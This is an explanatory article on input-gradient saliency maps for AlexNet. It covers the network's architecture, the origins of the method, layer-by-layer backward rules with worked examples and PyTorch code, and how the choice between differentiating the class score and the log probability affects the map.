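# Input-gradient saliency maps for AlexNet and what they show about where a class is detected

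## What is AlexNet, and what is an input gradient?

An input-gradient saliency map shows how sensitive an image classifier's output for a chosen class, such as "cat", is to each pixel of an image. A pixel appears bright if a tiny change in its colour would noticeably shift that output, and dark if the change would do almost nothing. Researchers first made such maps for large image classifiers in 2013, using a close relative of AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet recognition contest in 2012. A common lecture example applies the method to AlexNet itself and a photograph of a cat. The resulting map is speckled and follows the cat only roughly, so it is not obvious what it shows about where the network detects the cat.

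### AlexNet as a chain of feature detectors

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto in 2012. They trained it on photographs from ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures from the web. The full collection holds about 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) points out that people often use the name for the subset used in the ImageNet contest, which has 1,000 categories and roughly 1.28 million training images. AlexNet sorts pictures into those 1,000 categories.

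The contest counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among a system's five best guesses. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) reports an error of 15.3% for the Toronto entry, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks. The single network now called AlexNet had an error of 18.2%.

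AlexNet takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels as input. This gives the network 150,528 numbers, which are the red, green and blue values of each pixel minus the average over the training images. Eight layers of learned feature detectors follow, each processing the output of the previous layer.

The first five layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer has a set of small filters, which are grids of weights. The network slides each filter across the layer's input, and at each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. A large sum means that the patch of input under the filter resembles the filter's pattern. Because the same filter is used at every position, it can detect its pattern anywhere in the picture. The sums for one filter, arranged by position, form a feature map. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters. After training, most of them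 respond to edges and stripes of a certain direction and fineness, and the rest respond to blobs of colour.

Between layers, a ReLU passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero. Max pooling, which follows three of the convolutional layers, keeps the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood of a feature map. The neighbourhoods are spaced two positions apart, so the map shrinks to about half its width and the exact position of a feature matters less. The last three layers are fully connected, which means that every unit takes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs, and the results are no longer arranged in a grid of positions.

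| Layer | Filters or units | Filter size | Output grid | Max pooling afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 96 | 11 × 11 | 55 × 55 | yes |
| Convolutional 2 | 256 | 5 × 5 | 27 × 27 | yes |
| Convolutional 3 | 384 | 3 × 3 | 13 × 13 | no |
| Convolutional 4 | 384 | 3 × 3 | 13 × 13 | no |
| Convolutional 5 | 256 | 3 × 3 | 13 × 13 | yes |
| Fully connected 1 | 4,096 | – | – | no |
| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 | – | – | no |
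| Fully connected 3 | 1,000 | – | – | no |

The 1,000 numbers that leave the last layer are the class scores, also known as logits. The score of class c is S_c, and it can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

p_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

With only three classes and scores of 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The log probability, log p_c, is the logarithm of the probability of class c. It is zero when the network gives class c a probability of 1, and becomes more negative as that probability falls. In the example, the highest-scoring class has a log probability of about −0.14.

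Training adjusted some 60 million weights to maximize the log probability of the correct label, averaged over the training images. Back-propagation computes how the network's performance depends on each weight. An input gradient comes from the same procedure, but the weights stay fixed and the pixels vary. In the course notes *Saliency Maps*, Sankaran (2026) warns students not to confuse the two gradients, which is easy to do because "the gradient" in machine learning nearly always means the one for the weights.

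### The derivative with respect to a pixel

The derivative of the cat score with respect to one input number x_i, such as the green value of a pixel near the cat's ear, is written ∂S_cat/∂x_i. It is the rate at which the score changes as x_i changes and every other input stays fixed. If the derivative is 0.02, raising x_i by a small amount δ raises the score by about 0.02δ. If the derivative is negative, raising x_i slightly lowers the score. The input gradient is the list of all 150,528 derivatives, one for each colour value of each pixel.

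Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approached the idea through a much simpler machine, the linear classifier. It gives each input number a weight, multiplies, and adds a constant:

S_c(x) = w_c · x + b_c

For a linear score, the derivative with respect to a pixel value is that value's weight. For a toy image of two pixels and the score S = 3x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 1, the derivatives are 3 and −0.5 for every image. A small change to the first pixel changes the score six times as much as the same change to the second, so it seems natural to call the first pixel more important.

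Even here, "important" can mean two things. A pixel's weight measures how much the score would change if the pixel changed. The pixel's current contribution to the score is its weight times its value, so a pixel whose value is zero adds nothing, however large its weight. (AlexNet subtracts the training average first, so zero stands for an average colour, not black.) The plain gradient measures only sensitivity to change. Sankaran lists a variant of the method that, for this sort of reason, multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value.

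AlexNet is nonlinear, so a single set of weights cannot describe how its scores depend on the pixels. The derivatives of a score can differ from one image to another, as a toy example with one ReLU shows. Let S = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂). For the image (1, 1), the expression 2x₁ − x₂ equals 1, so the ReLU passes it on and the derivatives are 2 and −1. For the image (0.2, 1), the expression equals −0.6, so the ReLU outputs zero. Both derivatives are then zero, because a small change to either pixel leaves the score at zero.

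Simonyan and his co-authors therefore fixed one image, x₀, and replaced the network near that image with the linear function that fits it best, the first-order Taylor expansion:

S_c(x) ≈ S_c(x₀) + w · (x − x₀), where w = ∂S_c/∂x at x₀

The vector w is the input gradient. It plays the same role as the weights in the linear classifier, and it gives the best linear approximation to the score for images close enough to x₀. The formula does not specify how close they must be. AlexNet contains several hundred thousand ReLUs, and any of them can switch on or off as the image changes, so the approximation at one photograph may be a poor guide to a noticeably different one. The gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, but viewers of a saliency map usually want to know the effect of larger ones, such as removing the ear entirely.

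To turn the gradient into a picture, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each derivative and kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. This gives one brightness value per pixel, or 50,176 for an image of AlexNet's input size, all from a single backward pass through the network. Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so the map doesn't show whether more light at a bright pixel would raise or lower the cat score.

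### How the method arose

Engineers and statisticians had long used forms of sensitivity analysis related to the input gradient. In about 2009, two groups began using input gradients to examine trained classifiers, almost simultaneously and with different aims.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, studied what a single unit deep inside a network responds to. They trained networks on handwritten digits and on small patches of natural images. Then, starting from an image of random pixel values, they computed the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the image, moved the image a step in the gradient's direction, and repeated this until the activation stopped growing. Nine different random starts mostly led to roughly the same picture. This method uses the input gradient to build a new image that strongly activates the unit,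 rather than to map a given photograph.

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2010) proposed using the gradient of the class probability at a particular example to explain why a classifier gave that example its label. They called this gradient an explanation vector. In their two-class version, the sign of each entry shows whether the probability rises or falls as the corresponding feature increases, and the size shows how much influence the feature has.

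One of their tests used 16 by 16 pixel images of the handwritten digits 2 and 8. The explanation vector for a "2" often picked out the missing strokes that would have turned it into an "8". That is a sensible explanation, and an early sign that a large derivative can fall on an empty part of the picture. In another test, they trained a classifier to predict which chemical compounds cause mutations. Its gradients largely agreed with what chemists already knew, as they were positive for nine of the ten molecular substructures with a known mutagenic effect.

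Baehrens and colleagues also described how explanation vectors fail where a probability peaks. The gradient there is zero, so the vector highlights no features, even though some clearly matter to the decision. The same problem can affect AlexNet when it gives a class a probability near 1, which is one reason it matters whether the gradient is taken of the score or the probability.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, at Oxford, brought the two lines of work together in 2013. They used the image-building method from Erhan's group to draw what a network had learned about a class. They also made maps of individual photographs, and acknowledged that Baehrens's group had used a similar technique. The scale was new, because their network classified everyday photographs into 1,000 classes and was trained on labels alone, with no boxes or outlines marking the objects. They wrote that the magnitude of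 the derivative shows which pixels one has to change least to affect the score most, and added, "One can expect that such pixels correspond to the object location in the image."

Most of the later argument about these maps is over whether large gradients fall on the object, as expected. The definition of a gradient does not guarantee this, so it has to be measured. A derivative is large wherever the score is sensitive to the input, and that can be outside the object. If photographs of boats nearly always contain water, for example, a network can learn to respond to water. The Oxford group supported the expectation with example pictures and a respectable result in the 2013 localisation contest, but they acknowledged that a map might capture only the most distinctive part of an object.

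### The cat in the lecture hall

The question is usually posed with an example from *Optimizing the Input*, a lecture by Grosse and Ba for a neural networks course at the University of Toronto. They use AlexNet to compute the gradient of log p(y = "cat" | x), the log probability of "cat" given a photograph x, with respect to the photograph. They present the resulting picture as an example of how input gradients can be hard to interpret. The label "cat" is shorthand, since ImageNet's 1,000 classes include several kinds of cat, such as tabby and Siamese, but no general "cat" class. Grosse and Ba differentiate the log probability, whereas the Oxford group differentiated the class score, and the two can give different maps.

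Their partial explanation for the poor picture is that the network checks for cats everywhere in the image, so a pixel may fit a cat in one position and count against a cat in another. They say the full explanation is beyond the scope of the course. Guerzhoy (2016) gave an earlier version of this explanation at Toronto in *Understanding How ConvNets See*, using a kitten, and described the gradient as mostly zero away from the object but still not very satisfying. Zemel's Columbia University lecture, *Interpretability*, also uses AlexNet and the log probability, but with a deer, and explains the noise differently, saying that the steepest directions reflect local sensitivity around the current pixel values.

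### Two names that cause confusion

Vision researchers used the term "saliency" before anyone applied it to gradients. Their saliency maps predict which parts of a scene stand out and draw a person's gaze, such as a red coat in a grey crowd. An input-gradient map depends on one network, one image and one class, not on where people look, so the red coat may be dark in it if the coat has no bearing on the class score. Sankaran notes that some methods for explaining networks highlight visually striking regions regardless of what the network has learned, and a viewer can easily mistake such a picture for a good explanation.

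"AlexNet" can also refer to any of several similar networks. Its makers called their system SuperVision. They split it across two graphics processors, with connections between the halves only at certain layers. They also trained a smaller version for one processor and contest versions with a sixth convolutional layer. The Oxford network of 2013 has AlexNet's eight layers but is narrower, with 64 filters instead of 96 in the first layer and 256 instead of 384 in the third and fourth. Its top-5 error on that contest's validation images was 17.7%, slightly lower than AlexNet's. Other close variants are CaffeNet, a re-implementation that came with the Caffe software, and CNN-S, a later Oxford design.

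Students today often meet yet another version of AlexNet. In *Interpretability*, a January 2026 lecture at the University of Washington, Farhadi and Pratt show an "AlexNet" with 64 first-layer filters and credit it to a 2014 paper by Krizhevsky. The pretrained AlexNet in torchvision, a widely used software library, follows that later design. These networks are so similar that findings on one are good evidence about the others, but a filter count or error rate given for "AlexNet" may belong to any of them.

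AlexNet is long outdated as a classifier. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that by 2015 newer networks had cut the error by a further factor of three, and accuracy on ImageNet kept rising until it levelled off around 2020. The gradient method has lasted better. Farhadi and Pratt still teach the 2013 recipe unchanged, including taking the absolute value of the gradient and keeping the largest value across the colour channels. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a textbook written largely by the AI model Claude, builds the maps from scratch on a small network that distinguishes cats from automobiles. *Interpretability* (Krishna and Kamath, 2026), another Washington lecture, teaches saliency methods and warns that an explanation can look plausible without being faithful to what the model does.

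## How is the map computed, layer by layer?

Computing a saliency map takes two passes through the network. The forward pass runs the photograph through AlexNet while the software records which ReLUs were active and which position had the largest value in each pooling neighbourhood. The backward pass starts at the class scores and works down to the pixels. At each layer, it computes the derivative of the chosen output with respect to each unit's value. Engineers often call this derivative the signal at the unit. The input gradient is the set of signals at the pixels.

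Every step applies the chain rule. If a unit feeds several units in the next layer, its gradient is the sum of their gradients, each multiplied by the rate at which that next-layer unit changes with the original unit. AlexNet's layers do only a few kinds of arithmetic, so a few rules cover the whole network.

### The starting signals

To differentiate the class score S_cat, the backward pass starts with 1 at the cat class and 0 at the other 999 classes. To differentiate log p_cat, it starts with 1 − p_cat at cat and −p_k at every other class k, which follows from the softmax formula. *MatConvNet* (2014), the manual for a convolutional network library, gives the same rule with the signs reversed, because training minimizes the negative log probability.

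In the earlier example with scores of 5, 3 and 1, the starting signals for the first class are 0.133, −0.117 and −0.016. They add up to zero, as they do for any set of scores.

### One rule for each kind of layer

In a fully connected layer, the forward pass multiplies the inputs by a table of weights, W, and adds a constant to each result. In AlexNet's last layer, W has 1,000 rows, one per class, and 4,096 columns, one per input. The backward pass multiplies by the transpose, Wᵀ, which swaps the rows and columns. To find the signal at an input, it multiplies each weight in that input's column of W by the signal at the matching class and adds the products. The constants don't appear in this calculation because they don't depend on the image.

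A convolutional layer works the same way with far fewer weights. The backward pass multiplies the signal at each output position by the filter's weights and adds the results to the signals for the input patch under the filter, so contributions add up where patches overlap. Simonyan and colleagues describe this as a convolution with the flipped filter, and Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, specify that each filter is flipped both vertically and horizontally. A filter with two weights, (1, −1), shows where the flip comes from. An input in the middle of a row contributes to two responses, first as the right-hand input with weight −1 and then as the left-hand input with weight 1. If the signals at those responses are g₁ and g₂, the input's signal is −g₁ + g₂, so the weights from left to right are now (−1, 1).

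In the backward pass, a ReLU passes the gradient through unchanged if the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass, and otherwise sets the gradient to zero. Only the forward input matters, so negative gradients can pass through as well as positive ones. Guided backpropagation changes this rule by also setting negative gradients to zero.

Max pooling sends the whole signal of each output back to the position that had the largest value in its neighbourhood, and the other eight positions get nothing from that output. Zeiler and Fergus call the recorded locations of these maxima "switches". The last pooling layer has 43,264 inputs but only 9,216 outputs, so at most 21% of the inputs can receive a signal. AlexNet's neighbourhoods overlap, so one position can have the largest value in more than one of them, and its signals then add up.

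The original AlexNet has one more operation, local response normalisation, after the first and second convolutional layers. It damps a feature map's value a_i at a given position if neighbouring maps also respond strongly there:

b_i = a_i / (2 + 0.0001 · Σ a_j²)^0.75

The sum in local response normalisation runs over five adjacent feature maps at the same position, including map i itself. The backward pass mainly multiplies the signal by the same damping factor as the forward pass, which is about 0.59 where activity is low and smaller where it is high. It also subtracts a second term, because a stronger response in one map weakens the normalised responses of its neighbours. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that the operation lowered their top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points. Many later versions of AlexNet omit it, including the one in PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.alexnet*.

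Dropout needs no backward rule because it must be off when the map is computed. During training, it sets a random half of the units in the first two fully connected layers to zero at each step. To classify a photograph after training, the original AlexNet uses all of these units and halves their outputs. This also halves the backward signal at each of the two layers, but it scales every pixel of the map equally, so the picture stays the same once the software rescales its brightness. If dropout is left on by mistake, each run drops a different random set of units, so the same photograph gives a different map each time.

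For a version without normalisation, such as torchvision's, these rules combine into one formula. For a given photograph, each layer's backward step is multiplication by a matrix:

∇ log p_c = C₁ᵀ D₁ P₁ᵀ C₂ᵀ D₂ P₂ᵀ C₃ᵀ D₃ C₄ᵀ D₄ C₅ᵀ D₅ P₅ᵀ W₆ᵀ D₆ W₇ᵀ D₇ W₈ᵀ (e_c − p)

C stands for a convolution, W for a fully connected layer, D for a set of ReLU gates (zeros and ones on the diagonal) and P for a set of pooling winners. The vector e_c has a 1 for class c and 0 elsewhere, and p holds the 1,000 probabilities. The calculation runs from right to left. The matrices C and W are the same for every photograph, so only the gates, the winners and the probabilities depend on the image. If the starting vector is that of the class score, the map doesn't depend on the probabilities either, so two photographs with the same open gates and the same winners would get identical maps, even if their colours differed.

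### The size of each step in AlexNet

The next table follows the signals for log p_cat through the original network, from the scores down to the pixels.

| Step | What the backward pass does | Signals after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | sets the starting signals | 1,000 |
| Fully connected 3 | transposed weights | 4,096 |
| Fully connected 2 | gates, then transposed weights | 4,096 |
| Fully connected 1 | gates, then transposed weights | 6 × 6 × 256 |
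| Last max pooling | signals go to the winners | 13 × 13 × 256 |
| Convolutional 5 | gates, then flipped 3 × 3 filters | 13 × 13 × 384 |
| Convolutional 4 | gates, then flipped 3 × 3 filters | 13 × 13 × 384 |
| Convolutional 3 | gates, then flipped 3 × 3 filters | 13 × 13 × 256 |
| Second max pooling | signals go to the winners, then normalisation | 27 × 27 × 256 |
| Convolutional 2 | gates, then flipped 5 × 5 filters | 27 × 27 × 96 |
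| First max pooling | signals go to the winners, then normalisation | 55 × 55 × 96 |
| Convolutional 1 | gates, then flipped 11 × 11 filters | 224 × 224 × 3 |

AlexNet's split across two graphics processors also limits the backward pass. Filters in the second, fourth and fifth layers take input only from the previous layer's feature maps on the same processor, so they pass gradients back only to those maps.

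The input size given in the original paper is inconsistent with the size of the network's first layer. Krizhevsky and colleagues give the input as 224 by 224 pixels, with first-layer filters 11 pixels wide that move 4 pixels at a time. The number of filter positions along a row is then (224 − 11) / 4 + 1 = 54.25, which rounds down to 54, but the network has 55. Georgia Tech's lecture slides *L8 CNN* use an input of 227 pixels, for which the formula gives exactly 55. The torchvision version keeps 224 and adds two rows or columns of zeros on each side, which also gives 55. The paper's count of 253,440 units in the first layer is also inconsistent with the layer's size, since 55 × 55 × 96 is 290,400. Its counts for the other layers match the table.

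### A four-pixel example

A network small enough to work through by hand illustrates all of these rules except the one for normalisation. Guerzhoy's slides use a similar example, with three pixels and letters for the weights. Here the input is four grey pixels, (4, 1, 3, 2), and the single filter, (1, −1), responds where brightness drops from left to right. Its responses at the three positions are 4 − 1 = 3, 1 − 3 = −2 and 3 − 2 = 1. The ReLU turns these into (3, 0, 1), and max pooling over all three keeps h = 3. The dog score is always 0 and the cat score is S_cat = h − 2 = 1, so the softmax gives p_cat = e / (e + 1) ≈ 0.731.

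| Stage | Forward values | Backward signals |
|---|---|---|
| Scores (cat, dog) | 1, 0 | 0.269, −0.269 |
| After max pooling | 3 | 0.269 |
| After the ReLU | 3, 0, 1 | 0.269, 0, 0 |
| Filter responses | 3, −2, 1 | 0.269, 0, 0 |
| Pixels | 4, 1, 3, 2 | 0.269, −0.269, 0, 0 |

The starting signal at cat is 1 − 0.731 = 0.269. The signal at dog is −0.269, but it stops there because the dog score is a constant. Max pooling sends the cat signal to the first position, where the gate is open. Multiplying it by the filter's two weights gives 0.269 for the first pixel and −0.269 for the second. The gradient of log p_cat is therefore 0.269 × (1, −1, 0, 0).

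A small change to the input confirms the result. Raising the first pixel from 4 to 4.1 raises h to 3.1 and the cat score to 1.1, so log p_cat goes from −0.3133 to −0.2873. This rise of 0.0259 is close to the gradient's estimate of 0.1 × 0.269 = 0.0269. The estimate is slightly high because the log probability flattens as p_cat approaches 1.

In the saliency map, the first two pixels would be equally bright and the last two black, even though the filter also detected a drop in brightness between the third and fourth pixels. That detection gets no gradient because max pooling selected the stronger one, between the first and second pixels. Raising the third pixel slightly doesn't change the score, but once it passes 5, max pooling selects the third position instead and the score starts to rise. If the first pixel falls from 4 to 1, the first detection vanishes, and a straight-line extrapolation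 from the gradient predicts that the cat score will fall by 3. It falls by only 2, because max pooling then selects the second detection.

### Uneven coverage in the first layer

In the last step down to the pixels, some pixels receive gradient from more filter positions than others, because AlexNet's first-layer filters are 11 pixels wide and move 4 pixels at a time, and 11 is not a multiple of 4. If the image's columns are numbered from 0, the filter positions start at columns 0, 4, 8, 12 and so on. Column 8 lies under three positions, which start at 0, 4 and 8. Column 11 lies under only two, because the position that starts at 0 ends at column 10 and the one after 8 starts at column 12. Away from the edges, three columns in every four lie under three positions and the fourth lies under two.

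The same holds for the rows, so the number of filter positions covering a pixel is its row count times its column count. Out of every 16 interior pixels, 9 lie under nine positions, 6 lie under six, and 1 lies under four. With 96 filters, the derivative for one colour value is a sum of up to 864 products for a pixel under nine positions and up to 384 for a pixel under four. Many of these products are zero because a ReLU was inactive or max pooling selected a different value. A row or column at the very edge of the image lies under a single position.

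Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, describe this effect for convolutional networks in general. They studied image generators, whose output often shows a faint checkerboard when the filter size is not a multiple of the stride, the distance a filter moves at each step. The backward pass of an ordinary convolution does the same arithmetic, so some pixels receive much more gradient than their neighbours simply because of their position. A network could in principle learn weights that correct this, but in their experience image generators struggle to do so.

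Equal coverage wouldn't remove the pattern entirely. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024), a study of later networks, mainly ResNets, gives the example of a 2 by 2 filter that moves two pixels at a time, so it covers each pixel exactly once. Three of its weights are 1 and the fourth is −1. The gradient of the summed responses is then −1 at one pixel in four and 1 at the rest, because each pixel is multiplied by only one of the four weights. In AlexNet, an interior pixel lines up with between 4 and 9 of the 121 positions in each filter, and which ones depends on where the pixel falls in a repeating 4 by 4 block of pixels.

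Pooling also adds unevenness. With 3 by 3 neighbourhoods spaced two positions apart, an interior position belongs to one, two or four of them, so some positions can receive a gradient from four neighbourhoods and others from only one. Strides and pooling both contribute to the speckle in the finished maps. For ResNet50, a later network, *Saliency strikes back* (2023) identifies max pooling as a primary source of the fine-grained patterns.

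Zeiler and Fergus found a related problem in AlexNet's forward pass. Their visualizations of its second layer showed artifacts, which they attributed to the first layer's stride of 4. Changing the first layer to filters 7 pixels wide with a stride of 2 removed the artifacts and improved accuracy. Coverage is still uneven in their design, but less so than in AlexNet, because each interior pixel lies under 9, 12 or 16 filter positions.

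### From three derivatives to one brightness

The backward pass produces three derivatives per pixel, which must be combined into one value for the map. Suppose a pixel has derivatives of 0.02 for red, −0.03 for green and 0.01 for blue. The 2013 rule of Simonyan and colleagues takes the largest absolute value, which is 0.03. Adding the absolute values gives 0.06, while adding the signed values gives zero because the effects of brightening all three colours equally cancel out.

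The choice can therefore determine whether a pixel shows up. The signed sum measures how the output responds when the pixel gets lighter or darker, so it misses a pixel where only a change of hue would matter. The largest absolute value picks up sensitivity to any one colour. In *Visualizing the processing in the input*, a lecture with PyTorch code, Fleuret uses the signed sum for his AlexNet maps, so they are not directly comparable with the 2013 pictures, even though both show "the gradient". For SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the photograph, he adds up absolute values instead.

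A signed map keeps the direction of each effect, which absolute values discard. It shows zero as a neutral colour such as mid-grey, with positive values lighter and negative ones darker. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) found that whether signs are useful depends on the images. MNIST's handwritten digits are always white on black, so a positive derivative counts in favour of the class. For ImageNet photographs, tested on Inception v3 rather than AlexNet, absolute values gave clearer maps. The paper suggests this may be because the sign depends on the setting, since the derivatives for the class "ball" would be negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark one.

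Multiplying each derivative by the pixel's value tends to give a sharper map, but Smilkov and colleagues note that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. An edge between black and white in the photograph can produce an edge in the map even where the gradient has none.

### Outliers and averaged crops

A few pixels usually have far larger derivatives than the rest. Smilkov and colleagues warn that the map may look almost entirely black if the largest derivative sets the top of the brightness scale. They cap the values at the 99th percentile, so about 500 pixels in a 224 by 224 map share the maximum brightness. The capped map shows much more of the weaker structure, but it no longer shows which pixel had the largest derivative, so a test that depends on the single brightest point should use the uncapped values.

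Simonyan and colleagues made each saliency map they published in 2013 by averaging ten maps, one for each version of the photograph that AlexNet uses when it averages its predictions. The ten versions are 224-pixel-wide crops from the four corners and centre of a 256 by 256 image, and the mirror images of those crops. Before averaging, the maps from mirrored crops have to be flipped back, and every map has to be shifted to its crop's position in the image. Averaging partly cancels random speckle, so a map from a single backward pass is likely to look rougher than the published ones.

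The averaging does little to even out the coverage, however. AlexNet's crops start 0, 16 or 32 pixels from the edge, all multiples of the stride of 4, so the same rows and columns of the photograph are covered by fewer filter positions in all five unmirrored crops. Odena and colleagues point out that shifting an image by varying amounts can cancel some checkerboard patterns, but this would require shifts that are not multiples of the stride.

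### The calculation in PyTorch

Modern software performs the whole backward pass automatically. This version computes the map for "tabby", one of ImageNet's cat classes, with torchvision's AlexNet:

```python
import torch
from PIL import Image
from torchvision.models import alexnet, AlexNet_Weights

weights = AlexNet_Weights.IMAGENET1K_V1
model = alexnet(weights=weights).eval()      # eval() turns dropout off

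photo = Image.open("cat.jpg").convert("RGB")
x = weights.transforms()(photo).unsqueeze(0)
x.requires_grad_()                           # the pixels are the variables

scores = model(x).squeeze(0)                 # 1,000 class scores
c = 281                                      # tabby
output = scores.log_softmax(dim=0)[c]        # log p_c; scores[c] gives S_c
grad, = torch.autograd.grad(output, x)       # 1 x 3 x 224 x 224

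saliency = grad.squeeze(0).abs().amax(dim=0) # largest absolute value
cap = saliency.quantile(0.99)
picture = (saliency / cap).clamp(max=1)      # 0 is black, 1 is white
```

The model returns class scores without a softmax, so the code has to apply one to get the log probability. Fleuret recommends torch.autograd.grad because it returns the gradient for the pixels without changing the stored gradients for the weights. Replacing abs().amax(dim=0) with sum(dim=0) gives the signed sum, which needs a grey scale centred on zero. Replacing it with abs().sum(dim=0) gives the sum of absolute values.

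The transforms() line also changes the photograph before it reaches the network. According to PyTorch's *alexnet* documentation page, it resizes the photograph to 256 pixels and keeps only the central 224, so the ear of a cat near the edge may be cropped out. It then subtracts an average from each colour and divides by 0.229 for red, 0.224 for green and 0.225 for blue. Because these divisors are so similar, taking the derivatives with respect to the original colour values instead would change the balance between the three by only about 2%.

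## Which output should be differentiated: score, probability or log probability?

Changing one line of the PyTorch code above switches the output from the log probability to the class score, which changes what a bright pixel means. A pixel is bright in the score map if slightly changing it would change the cat score, whatever happens to the other classes, and bright in the log-probability map if it would change the cat score relative to the other classes' scores. The better choice depends on what the viewer wants to know, and researchers still disagree about the default.

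### How the three gradients are related

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

log p_c = S_c − log Σ_k exp(S_k)

The derivative of the last term is the average of all the classes' score gradients, in which each class counts in proportion to its probability. Therefore

∇ log p_c = ∇S_c − Σ_k p_k ∇S_k

If brightening a pixel raises all 1,000 scores equally, the two terms cancel and the derivative is zero.

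The chain rule also gives ∇p_c = p_c ∇ log p_c. For any one photograph, p_c is a single number, so the probability and log-probability gradients differ only by a constant factor, and their maps look the same once the software has rescaled their brightness. The gradient of the training loss, −log p_c, also gives the same map if absolute values set the brightness. The main choice is therefore between differentiating the score and differentiating a quantity computed after the softmax.

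Class c is itself part of the sum. Taking it out shows the role of the rivals more clearly:

∇ log p_c = (1 − p_c) (∇S_c − Σ_{k≠c} a_k ∇S_k), where a_k = p_k / (1 − p_c)

The weights a_k add up to 1 and give each other class's share of the remaining probability. The bracketed term is the score gradient of class c minus a weighted average of the other classes' score gradients. The factor in front of it shrinks towards zero as p_c approaches 1.

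### A fur pixel and an ear pixel

Suppose a network with three classes gives a photograph probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.05 for car. Brightening a pixel on the fur raises the cat and dog scores equally, since both animals have fur. Brightening a pixel on a pointed ear raises the cat score and lowers the dog score. The photograph also shows part of a dog, and brightening one pixel there affects only the dog score.

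| Pixel | Derivatives of the cat, dog and car scores | Derivative of the cat score | Derivative of log p_cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 2, 2, 0 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Ear | 1, −1, 0 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Dog | 0, 2, 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

For the fur pixel, the weighted average is 0.7 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.9, which leaves 2 − 1.9 = 0.1. For the ear pixel, it is 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45, which leaves 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. The fur therefore ranks first in the cat-score map, while the ear ranks first in the log-probability map. Both rankings are correct, because the fur is strong evidence for an animal but does little to separate a cat from a dog.

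The log-probability map also depends on which other classes are likely. If the dog and the car swap probabilities, the fur pixel's derivative rises to 0.5, because fur separates cats from cars very well, and the ear pixel's falls to 0.35. The fur pixel then ranks first in the log-probability map, while the score map stays the same.

Taking the absolute value of the log-probability gradient hides whether brightening a pixel makes the class more or less likely. Brightening the dog pixel makes "cat" less likely, so its derivative is negative, but in an absolute-value map it is almost as bright as the ear. If two classes share all the probability between them, their log-probability gradients are exact opposites up to scale, so signed maps distinguish the two classes but absolute-value maps are identical up to scale.

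### When the network is almost certain

If p_cat rises to 0.999 and the dog and car keep their relative shares of the rest, every log-probability derivative in the table becomes 300 times smaller. Rescaling the brightness restores a single map, but the change in size matters when software averages several gradients. A crop with p_cat = 0.99 has a factor of 0.01 in front of the bracket and a crop with p_cat = 0.6 has a factor of 0.4, so the less certain crop can count 40 times as much in the average. Simonyan and colleagues averaged score gradients, which don't have this factor.

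Rounding is a second problem. The usual 32-bit arithmetic rounds a probability above about 0.99999997 to exactly 1. The starting signal for the class, 1 − p_c, then becomes zero, while the tiny signals for the other classes remain nonzero, so the map shows only their part of the gradient. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) gives an extreme example, in which the later network ResNet-18 assigned "axolotl" a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The example uses Grad-CAM, which weights a late layer's feature maps by their gradients and sums them into a coarse map. Its map highlighted the axolotl when computed from the score but not when computed from the probability.

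One remedy is to differentiate the log odds, log(p_c / (1 − p_c)). Their gradient is exactly the bracket in the formula above, without the shrinking factor. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) makes this change for a different task, tracing a language model's answers to its training documents, and shows that the starting signals then stay well above zero however confident the model is. In the code for AlexNet, the log odds take two lines:

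```python
rivals = torch.cat([scores[:c], scores[c+1:]])
output = scores[c] - rivals.logsumexp(dim=0)   # log odds of class c
```

For a single photograph, this gives the same picture as the log probability but avoids the rounding error. It also keeps confident crops from counting less in an average over crops.

### The case for the score

Simonyan and colleagues first used the score for a different task, drawing an image that represents a class. They chose it over the probability because an optimiser can raise the probability of "cat" by lowering the scores of the other classes, without making the image any more like a cat. They also tried optimising the probability and found the results "not visually prominent". They then used the score for saliency maps without arguing for it separately.

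The argument applies only partly to saliency maps. A saliency map is computed for an existing photograph, so there is no optimisation that could make the image stop resembling a cat. But the log-probability gradient still mixes evidence for the cat with evidence against rival classes, as the dog pixel shows. This mixing is a fault in a map meant to show where the cat is, but it is needed in one meant to show why the network chose "cat" over "dog".

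In another example from *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, a photograph shows a tiger cat and a boxer dog. Grad-CAM for "tiger cat" wrongly highlighted the boxer when it used the score, but not when it used the probability. Presumably the boxer's features also raised the tiger cat's score, and subtracting the rival classes' maps removed them. Grad-CAM also discards negative values at the end, so evidence against the cat disappears. An ordinary saliency map with absolute values shows that evidence as bright, so the dog can appear in it with either output.

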